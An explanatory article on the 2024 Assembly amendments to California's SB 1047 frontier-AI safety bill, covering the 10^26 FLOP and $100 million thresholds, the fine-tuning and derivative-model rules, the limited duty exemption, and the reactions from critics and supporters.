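# The 2024 Assembly amendments to California's SB 1047 and the $100 million threshold

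## The bill as it reached the Assembly in May 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. It would have required companies training such models to secure them against theft, test whether they could cause catastrophes, and withhold any that still posed an unreasonably high risk. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the vote as broadly bipartisan. The Assembly passed an amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

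In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are usually outside groups that help draft it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Economic Security California, which works on economic policy; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for work on machine learning, endorsed the bill in the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

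### Compute, fine-tuning and open weights

For the purposes of this bill, a modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a simple arithmetic operation. The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute.

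SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill's definition of a computing cluster began at machines capable of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener put the largest models yet trained at only about 10^25. He explained that compute gives an early warning of ability because the average performance of models rises fairly predictably with it, even if performance on any single task does not. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same 10^26 figure for its reporting rules.

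Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which adjusts its weights. A company might fine-tune a general model on legal documents to make it better at contracts. Fine-tuning normally takes far less compute than the original training.

Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, because its developer publishes the weights for others to download, run and alter. The bill's term for such a model was "open-source artificial intelligence model". A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers only send it requests. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that outsiders can examine an open model, which helps them find its faults, but can just as easily change it for the worse. The developer also cannot recall the copies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q and A on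 Proposed SB 1047*, advised developers to assume that a malicious user would first strip out the safeguards.

### Duties before training and before release

The harms that the bill addressed were large ones. A "hazardous capability" meant that someone could use the model to bring about any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
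- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model, meaning one large or capable enough to be subject to the bill's duties. Drafts from this period mainly used the term "hazardous capability" and used "critical harm" for the harms themselves.

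Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to protect it against intruders and build in a way to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to follow industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created to oversee developers. It had to write a safety and security protocol that set out which tests it would run, which results would count as reassuring and what would trigger a shutdown. The tests had to allow for what outside experts could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

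The bill required the developer to test a model after training. A model that did not pass could still be released, but only with reasonable safeguards against anyone using it, or a version derived from it, to cause a critical harm. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to certify its compliance each year under penalty of perjury, and it had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

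Only the Attorney General could sue. The civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, that meant at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The rest of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

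### Which models the bill covered

These requirements applied only to covered models. As the Senate passed it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one that met either a compute test or a performance test. The compute test was more than 10^26 FLOP of training. A model met the performance test if its developer had used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to do as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", judged by the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

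The drafters added the performance test because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A fixed compute threshold alone would miss later models that were just as capable as the ones it covered in 2024. But the performance test was itself fixed at a 2024 level, which was bound to become cheaper to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every year, and that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million in 2024. By 2027 a developer could reach the same performance with an eighth of the compute, for $12.5 million. By 2030 the cost would be about $1.6 million, or less if computing itself had become cheaper. A rule that at first applied to a handful of giant companies would eventually have applied to university laboratories and modest startups too.

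Mowshowitz accepted that the test might cover many more companies by 2027. He did not consider this a defect, because a model with dangerous abilities is just as dangerous if it was cheap to make. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, considered the clause anticompetitive, a way to ensure that developers of smaller but equally good models bore the same compliance costs as the big firms. Mowshowitz replied that the bill had targeted ability from the start and used compute only as the best available approximation. That answers the charge about motive, but not the practical problem that developers can count operations in advance but have to guess at performance, and that benchmarks can be gamed. The Senate Judiciary Committee found the definition unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Even Mowshowitz wanted the wording to specify whether models would be compared with a good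 2024 model of that size or the weakest one.

The bill's limited duty exemption let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability in its model, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The developer could certify this after training, based on its tests. It could also do so before training if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than either a model that already held an exemption or a model that the bill did not cover and that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

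The comparison could exempt models behind the frontier. If a leading company trained the strongest model yet, tested it, found nothing alarming and certified the result, a smaller company planning a weaker model could cite that exemption and proceed without writing its own protocol. The performance test would have brought the smaller company under the bill, but the exemption would have released it once it filed a form. If the company had made an honest mistake, it could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied.

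The exemption was available only as long as someone could vouch that models at a given level of ability lacked hazardous capabilities. Once models at that level had such capabilities, every developer of one, however small, would owe the full set of duties. The phrase "all benchmarks" was also demanding, because scores are noisy and a model can trail the leaders on every test but one.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the scheme a catch-22, because developers had to certify a model before training it but could not test it until it existed. The Senate committee's staff answered that developers only had to determine whether they could certify the model. If they could not, as the staff expected in most cases, they could still train it with the safeguards in place. The staff read the text correctly, but the objection came up again in the Assembly, and amendments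 on 20 June removed the exemption.

### The gap in the rule on derivative models

The bill defined a derivative model as a copy of another model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. It imposed no duties on whoever made one. The original developer had to guard against critical harm from derivatives as well as from its own model. This is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, because a startup that adapts Llama for contract work should not have to repeat Meta's safety tests.

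The definition of a derivative model excluded only "entirely independently trained" models, so a model remained a derivative no matter how much further training it received. Mowshowitz described an invented company, Acme, that takes Meta's planned Llama-3 400B and trains it with another 10^27 FLOP, ten times the bill's threshold, to produce a far more capable model, Acme-5. Acme would have done most of the work and paid most of the cost. Under the Senate text, Acme-5 would still be a derivative, so Meta would be responsible for abilities it had not created and Acme would have no duties.

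A developer could therefore avoid the bill by training from an existing open model, however small. Read literally, the bill made nobody responsible for the new model if the starting model was too weak to be covered, because the original developer had no duties either. Quintin Pope, another critic, pointed out that the problem arose for every open model, no matter how harmless, since someone could always make it dangerous later. The Assembly privacy committee's staff also found that the definition didn't require the derivative to belong to somebody else, so a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt.

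Mowshowitz doubted that courts would accept such results but wanted the text fixed anyway. He proposed that a model should stop counting as a derivative once further training used more than 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The amendments of 5 June contained a 25 percent rule.

A numerical limit does not settle who should be responsible for cheap modifications, and people disagreed about this. Nick Moran compared the Senate's rule to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer might write something dangerous in one. His example was a model that had learned no chemistry, which someone then fine-tunes on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the original developer should be responsible in exactly that case, because if a small, cheap fine-tune is enough, most of the dangerous ability came with the model. He thought the blank book comparison was fair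 only where the later training cost about as much as the original. Charles Foster raised a harder case, in which one developer releases a safe model, a second releases an unsafe one, and a third party cheaply combines the two. A limit on fine-tuning would not protect the first developer in that case. Mowshowitz proposed changing the comparison in the definition of hazardous capability, so that a model counted as hazardous only if it made the harm easier than safe covered models already did.

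### What the critics objected to

Mowshowitz recounts in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the bill drew little notice at first, then a burst of hostile posts in the spring. Business groups had objected earlier. In April CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, argued that AI safety rules should be federal and should address risky uses instead of the technology. It also said that liability should fall on people who intend harm, not on developers who cannot foresee every use, and that duties to report incidents and shut models down would deter companies from releasing open models. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the feared catastrophes "speculative fiction".

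Open-source critics also worried about the $500 million figure. Pope reasoned that cybercriminals did about $12.5 billion of damage in 2023, and that if 5 percent of them used the best open model available, the damage by those users would exceed $500 million even if the model had made no difference. Mowshowitz replied that the bill counted only attacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crimes and threats of similar severity, though he agreed that the drafters should make this clearer. Another campaign text, *Block SB 1047*, argued that the bill gave developers a bad choice between risking a felony charge if they wrongly claimed the exemption and facing a long compliance process if they did not claim it.

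Wiener answered on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that perjury meant lying on purpose, not making an honest mistake, and that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released a model's weights and no longer controlled the copies. He described the models at issue as "today costing over $100 million", much as his office had in February, but the bill's definition of a covered model included no dollar figure, so it could have covered cheaper models as costs fell. The bill's text also supported the complaint about other people's modifications. Wiener said he was considering changes to the definitions of covered model and derivative model.

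### The route through the Assembly

He could make those changes without waiting for a committee, because the California State Assembly lets a bill's author submit "author's amendments" before a hearing. The chair of the committee that has the bill signs them, and the Assembly adopts them without a hearing or a committee recommendation. California Globe's *What Are the Two Types of Author's Amendments?* notes that the committee generally has no say in their content, so they show what the author wants. Committee amendments come from the committee, which can require them as a condition of its approval. In practice, an author often accepts a committee's changes at the hearing, and people then call those author's amendments too.

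The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was to hear SB 1047 first, on 18 June, followed by the Judiciary Committee. Because the bill would cost the state money, it then had to go through the Appropriations Committee before the full Assembly could vote on it. If the Assembly changed the bill, the Senate would have to agree to the new version before it reached the governor. Wiener submitted his own amendments on 5 June, before the first hearing.

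## The amendments of 5 June: the $100 million floor and the 25 percent rule

Wiener announced the main change before the new text appeared. Transformer's *Wiener*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, reports that he told a town hall meeting that a covered model would soon have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as exceed 10^26 FLOP. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill targeted a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Wiener also promised to add the limit on the shutdown duty that he had described in May, and to clarify that a developer would not be liable for its model's effects once someone else had significantly fine-tuned it. The amendments of 5 June included all three changes.

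### What counted as a covered model

The Senate's version covered a model that met either the compute test or the performance test. In its text of 5 June, the California Legislature deleted the performance test and added a cost test. A covered model now had to meet two conditions at once:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations
- that amount of computing would cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer at the time of training"

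The amount a developer had actually paid did not matter, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not use its low costs to stay outside the bill. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that a developer close to the limit could improve its model by spending money on better training data without crossing the limit.

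From 2026 the floor would rise each year with California's consumer price index, and the Frontier Model Division would publish the new amount. Developers needed the cloud price just as much, but no one was required to publish it.

The definition covered no model known in mid-2024. In July, Foley & Lardner put the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, and expected models to pass the threshold within a year. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, put the leading models at only about a tenth of the threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, would also have fallen outside the definition. Anthropic said in a note posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that the model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of a few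 tens of millions of dollars.

### How cheaper computing raises the threshold

The cost of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 depended on the chip. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated it that March in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, would manage 40 percent of that in practice and cost $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million. For the older A100, at 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million. Mowshowitz cited these estimates as $70 million and $110 million.

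Let c be the cost of 10^26 FLOP in millions of dollars. Then $100 million buys 10^26 × 100/c operations. Since a covered model had to exceed both limits, the effective threshold was the larger of the two:

effective threshold = max(10^26, 10^26 × 100/c)

| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys | Effective threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 0.91 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $70 million | 1.43 × 10^26 | 1.43 × 10^26 |
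| $35 million | 2.86 × 10^26 | 2.86 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 10^27 | 10^27 |

The floor has no effect as long as 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million. Once it costs less, the dollar figure alone sets the threshold, which doubles each time the price of compute halves. The floor also rises with inflation. At 3 percent a year, it would reach about $116 million after five adjustments, which would raise the threshold in the third row from 2.9 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

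It is not clear which row applied in June 2024. Clark's $2 an hour assumed a bulk discount, whereas the bill used the average market price, which was probably higher. He also suggested multiplying the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which raises the H100 figure from $70 million to $104 million per 10^26 FLOP. The bill did not make clear whether a developer had to count this wasted compute, which could determine whether a model was covered. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have fallen outside the bill at the lower figure, which values its compute at $84 million, but within it at the higher figure, which values it at $125 million. A developer could have defended either figure as a reasonable assessment.

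Better training methods widen the gap further. Suppose again that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every year, and that the price of compute halves every two years. If 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2024, the same money would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028, and each operation would achieve sixteen times as much. A model just below the floor would then perform like one trained in 2024 with 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP. By then, the Senate's performance test would have covered models costing about $1.6 million or more.

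Only new legislation could lower the floor. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the Legislature might have to lower it if 10^26 FLOP of training compute came to cost less than $100 million and models trained with that much compute turned out to be widely dangerous.

### When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner

Under the May text, a model remained a derivative no matter how much further training it received. Under the California Legislature's new text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original counted as a different model. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, its developer remained responsible for versions fine-tuned with up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Acme, the invented company that trains Meta's model with another 10^27 FLOP, would now have to meet the developer's duties for Acme-5 itself, if that compute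 was worth more than $100 million.

A fine-tuner can apply the 25 percent rule only if it knows how much compute was used to train the original model, which companies often keep secret. The amendments therefore required any developer that released a model others could fine-tune to give fine-tuners enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold. The obvious way to comply was to disclose the number of FLOP used in training.

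Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a quarter of the original compute, so the original developer remained responsible for almost every adapted version, including one whose safeguards somebody had removed with little compute. The rule shifted responsibility only in the extreme case of a new model built on top of an old one.

The 25 percent rule left a gap even when fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. Suppose a company takes a covered model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. That is more than a quarter of the original compute, so the original developer is no longer responsible. The new model is covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP and costs more than $100 million. If the original training counts towards that total, the model meets at least the compute test. If only the fine-tuning counts, nobody owes any duties for a model at least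 as large as the covered one it came from. The text did not specify which training to count. On 20 June the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number.

Nick Moran, who had made the blank book comparison, noticed a different problem with very large originals. If the original model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a quarter of that is 2 × 10^26. Another company could add 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to exceed the compute threshold on its own, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. Mowshowitz had earlier proposed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which would have prevented this, but the drafters adopted only the percentage. He doubted that anyone would train such a model or that a court would blame the original developer, but he agreed that the possibility could discourage open releases and again suggested a cap.

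### Copies outside the developer's control

The May text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer that "a person" controlled. The new text replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded copies that people had obtained under a licence the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. Open-weight models usually have such a licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the model. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

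The duty to report safety incidents changed in the same way. A developer had to report incidents affecting its covered model and any derivative "within the custody, control, or possession of the developer". Because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, developers no longer had to report incidents affecting copies on other people's machines.

Other duties did extend to those copies. Before releasing a covered model that had no exemption, a developer still had to take reasonable precautions against anyone using a derivative to cause a critical harm, and set reasonable requirements for people who made derivatives. The developer of a closed model can keep enforcing such precautions after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to rely on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, on licence terms, or on the model not being dangerous to begin with.

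The amendments made that last condition easier to meet. Previously a capability was hazardous if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without any covered model. The amended test assumed that people could still use covered models that qualified for the limited duty exemption, so a new model that offered no more help than existing exempt models would no longer count as hazardous. Mowshowitz had asked for a change of this kind. One of his readers, who tests models for dangerous abilities, worried that the standard would slip, because each new model would fail the test only if it was noticeably more dangerous than the last. A series of models that each gave criminals a little more help could create a large danger without any one of them failing.

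The amendments also relaxed the wording of the exemption. Developers had previously needed to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. They now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that there was none, which the text specified did not mean full or practical certainty. Civil penalties were still capped at 10 and 30 percent, but the caps were now based on the value of the training compute at cloud prices instead of the developer's non-labour costs. The maximum for a first violation was therefore always above $10 million, and a company could not reduce it by reporting low costs.

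### Mowshowitz's objections and the text

Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, published on 6 June, called the cost floor "The Big Flip" and the 25 percent rule "The Big Fix". He blamed the floor on industry lobbying and false claims about the bill, which he thought had pressured Wiener into it.

He objected that the amended bill would cover less over time, whereas the old version would have covered more. He was right about the text, which had nothing to offset falling compute prices. He also called the 10^26 requirement effectively dead because he expected the price of that much compute to fall below $100 million within the year. In June that was still a forecast. At his own higher estimate of $110 million for that much compute, the compute limit determined which models were covered. A month later, Foley & Lardner still treated the two limits as roughly equal, though the firm also expected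 $100 million to buy more compute over time.

Mowshowitz doubted that the floor would matter much in practice. He expected the largest companies to soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. A developer that spent less would be behind them, and under the old text it could have claimed the exemption by pointing to a stronger model that somebody had already tested. The floor would only save it a little paperwork.

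That holds only while the stronger models prove safe. If the leading models had hazardous capabilities, a cheaper model that caught up two years later would be dangerous too. The floor weakened the bill most in this situation, which was the one the bill was written for. The Senate text would have denied the cheaper model's developer the exemption, but under the new text the developer would have owed no duties if the compute was worth $100 million or less.

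Some of his readers still thought "severely weakened" was too strong. One argued that dangerous abilities would appear first in the most expensive models, whose developers (Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) the bill still covered. Another expected that by the time $100 million was enough to build a dangerous model, governments would have had years to respond. Both arguments depend on how much time passes between the first dangerous model and the first one that costs less than $100 million. If the gap is long, the Legislature can lower the floor in time. The second reader conceded that a sudden improvement in training methods could make it short.

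Mowshowitz welcomed the 25 percent rule as essentially his own suggestion, which it was, apart from the missing cap. He wanted the drafters to make clear that "fine-tuning" included further training on the scale used to create a model. The bill's definition already covered most of this, since it included any adjustment of the weights by training on new data after the initial training had ended. He rejected the view that any modification should end the original developer's responsibility. He thought that would mean having no rules for open models, because their safeguards are so easy to undo.

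He also said that nobody could now seriously claim the bill would burden academics or small businesses. The text supports him on developers' duties, since only developers who trained a model with more than $100 million of compute had to test it, write a protocol or certify anything. But many small firms build on models that large companies give away, and they would lose something if the bill made those companies more reluctant to publish weights. The cost floor did not address that risk. His stronger argument was that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run could afford to comply.

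*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, described the dispute similarly. The floor reassured smaller developers, but supporters of regulation complained that it weakened the bill and would make it outdated sooner. Wiener told critics that the bill left "startups free to innovate without any new burdens" and was still a work in progress.

### The first reactions

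Mowshowitz had predicted that the most vocal opponents would not change their minds, and he collected the first responses in the same week. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had been sceptical of the bill, approved of the new definition because he found it clearer, easier to enforce and fairer to small companies. If California later needed to cover more models, he preferred lowering the numbers to arguing about what "similar performance" meant. This approach deals well with the vagueness of the old test, but it requires the Legislature to keep up with the technology.

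Danielle Fong, an entrepreneur, thought the bill had improved but still opposed it because of its fees and her general distrust of government. Another critic opposed setting any threshold until AI had caused actual harm that lawmakers could base it on, and recalled that people had once feared GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz accepted this as an honest reason to oppose the bill. The computer scientist Andrew Ng repeated his case for regulating applications instead of models and pointed out that users can get around the safeguards of every current model. Mowshowitz was less patient with Ng, replying that this weakness was hardly a reason to do less and that Ng had ignored the new comparison with models outside the bill or exempt from it.

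Dean Ball, a policy writer and one of the bill's more careful opponents, acknowledged that its scope was narrower but thought the new text was more complex and arguably harder to comply with. Developers near the $100 million threshold had no official way to determine the market price of compute. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a mess. He blamed the pressure to prove that the bill would never affect small companies, and suggested that the Frontier Model Division regularly publish a price that developers could rely on.

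Ball also asked whether the 25 percent included the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Mowshowitz presumed that it did not but was willing to see the text clarified. Ball pointed out that the percentage had no dollar minimum. Someone could cross it cheaply by starting from a small or old model. Crossing it did not by itself make the result a covered model, because that still required more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million.

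Ball considered these changes details. He argued that the bill still contained what developers and academics had disliked most, the Frontier Model Division and civil and criminal liability for misuse that a developer could not control, and he concluded that it was still aimed at future open-source models. He overstated the criminal liability, because the bill's only crime was perjury in a certification. He had a point about civil liability, since the amended bill still required developers to guard against harmful derivatives. Mowshowitz answered that open models had already received exceptions from duties they could not meet, and that even light safety requirements would weigh more heavily on them because publishing the weights makes safety harder to achieve.

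## The committee rewrites of 20 June and 3 July, and the opponents' response

On 18 June, thirteen days after Wiener had amended the bill himself, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote most of it, and he accepted the changes at the hearing. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that the bill passed by 8 votes to 0, with three members not voting. One of the three, vice-chair Joe Patterson, said he had not had time to hear from the companies affected, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologised for the short notice and said she wanted a bill that people could understand and follow. The new text appeared on 20 June.

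In April CalChamber had called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". The rewrite addressed the first complaint more than the second. Ronak Daylami, who spoke for CalChamber at the hearing, acknowledged that the bill was now a more straightforward list of requirements but still strongly opposed it.

### The end of the exemption

The committee removed the limited duty exemption, which had let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that it was confusing to ask for this judgement before the model existed, which was the catch-22 CalChamber had described. They also thought it made little sense to treat models above a certain size as inherently risky and then exempt some of them.

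This answered the catch-22 objection as CalChamber had stated it. The committee also dropped the ban on starting to train while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. But a developer still needed a written protocol before training, and following it had to give "reasonable assurance" that the finished model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Daylami continued to call the requirements before training impossible, which overstated the problem, because reasonable assurance did not mean certainty and a protocol could set out later tests and conditions for shutting down. Developers still had to make some prediction about a model they had not built.

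For companies behind the frontier, the change made the bill stricter. A developer could no longer claim an exemption because its model was weaker than one already tested and found harmless. Mowshowitz had argued in early June that the cost floor would save such a developer only a little paperwork, since it could have claimed the exemption anyway. After 20 June, every duty applied once a model passed the two thresholds, so their exact values mattered more.

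Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the committee that testing a current model took less than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, according to CalMatters. That is at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. METR took no position on the bill.

The amendments also made two smaller changes. The first redefined "developer" to cover whoever trained the model. The old definition had excluded anyone who counted as a "computing cluster", and the staff worried that a company such as OpenAI could buy a cluster, train on it and claim not to be a developer. The second change required developers only to consider, rather than implement, guidance from the Frontier Model Division and standards bodies.

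### Which thresholds the state could change

The 5 June text had valued a model's compute at cloud prices "at the time of training", but training can last for months, and prices can change during it. The committee specified prices at the start of training. A model was therefore covered if its planned training run would cost $105 million at first-day prices, even if the same compute would have cost only $95 million on the last day.

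From 1 January 2027, the Frontier Model Division was to update the compute and fine-tuning thresholds every year by regulation. It had to follow the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. If it issued no regulation, the original thresholds would stay in force. Because the division would now help decide whom the law covered, the committee placed it under a five-member board with seats for the open-source community, industry and academia.

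The Division could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons why the compute threshold might need to move. Better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless and not worth the Division's time once far larger ones existed. The Division could have dealt with the second case by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it to 10^25 FLOP would not have covered the models in the first. At the 2024 estimates of $70 million to $110 million for 10^26 FLOP, 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million to $11 million, well below $100 million.

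Cheaper computing would have weakened the power further, because any compute threshold below what $100 million could buy would have had no effect. Mowshowitz later made the same point in *Guide to SB 1047*, writing that the compute condition could exclude models that the dollar figure would have covered but could not bring any in. Wiener presented the fixed $100 million floor as a reassurance to startups, and it did reassure them. But it also meant that the state office with the most information about dangerous models could not extend the law to models that cost less than that to train.

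### A fixed number for fine-tuning

The committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning. A copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less compute than this was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. A copy fine-tuned with at least this much was a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer.

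The two rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, since a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. Under the fixed number, the original developer stays responsible a little longer if the covered model is slightly smaller than that, and is freed sooner if it is larger.

| Compute used for the original model | Responsibility passed under the 25 percent rule | Responsibility passed under the fixed rule | Fixed threshold as a share of the original |
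|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 15% |
| 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.75% |

The last row is Nick Moran's case, in which another company could add more than 10^26 FLOP to a very large model and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The fixed number removed that possibility. Fine-tuners also no longer needed to know how much compute had gone into the original model, only whether it was a covered model, and the committee deleted the duty to tell them the amount. The new rule closed a gap that had left nobody responsible when a company fine-tuned a covered model past the 25 percent mark. Since only copies of covered models now counted as derivatives, the developer of a small, uncovered model was not responsible for what others built from it.

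The fine-tuning rule had no dollar floor. At the 2024 estimates, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost between $21 million and $33 million. A company that used that much compute to fine-tune a covered model would have had to meet the full set of duties for the resulting model, including the protocol, the tests and the yearly certification. If the cost of 10^26 FLOP fell to $10 million, $3 million of fine-tuning would have been enough to trigger those duties. Testing that cost $3 million would add 3 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 12 percent to the cost of a $25 million one.

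The committee staff were therefore not quite right that the requirements affected only models costing more than $100 million in computing power. The computing for the finished model did cost more than $100 million, including the original developer's share, but the company with the new duties might have paid for only a fifth of it. Opponents did not raise this at the two hearings, although it was a better argument about smaller companies than most of those they used. The August amendments added a separate $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

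### The committee's doubt about cheap modifications

The staff themselves doubted that the fine-tuning threshold was set at the right level. It made the original developer responsible for its model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

They compared amounts of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications that the staff thought roughly right. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples total roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text.

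For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If GPT-4 had been a covered model at the bottom of the range, where the threshold was 30 percent of the original compute, responsibility would have passed only after fine-tuning on about 3.9 trillion tokens, almost 20 million times as many as it takes to start changing the model's behaviour. Until then, the original developer would have had to take precautions against changes that other people made.

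The comparison does not show that 200,000 tokens can make a harmless model dangerous. A hundred examples can teach a model a new tone or to answer questions it used to refuse, but they cannot contain much weapons-building expertise, so most of that would have to be in the model already. The developer can look for it by removing the safeguards and testing the model, and the protocol the bill required had to describe how the tests would assess the risks of later modification. Fine-tuning on billions of tokens of specialist text is harder to anticipate and still well below the threshold. The staff also wrote of "guaranteeing" safety, while the bill asked for reasonable assurance and reasonable safeguards.

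Their remedy was to let the Division revise the number from 2027 as evidence came in. But the text used that number both to end the original developer's responsibility and to begin that of the company fine-tuning the model. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have freed the original developer much earlier, while also making a company that spent about $1 million on fine-tuning a covered model responsible for testing it against catastrophic harms.

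### Which harms counted

The committee removed a test that Wiener had refined on 5 June, under which a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Its staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the bill under that test because anyone can pick up a knife. The 20 June text excluded only harms from "otherwise publicly accessible" information that a model gave out.

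The staff called this solution imperfect, partly because the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. After the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, the California Legislature tightened the wording in its 3 July text to require that the information be accessible "from sources other than a covered model". This partly addressed the worry that standards would slip as each new model was compared with the last. A developer could not claim the exclusion for a dangerous recipe if the only public source was another developer's covered model. The exclusion applied only to information, so it did not protect a developer whose model carried out an attack itself.

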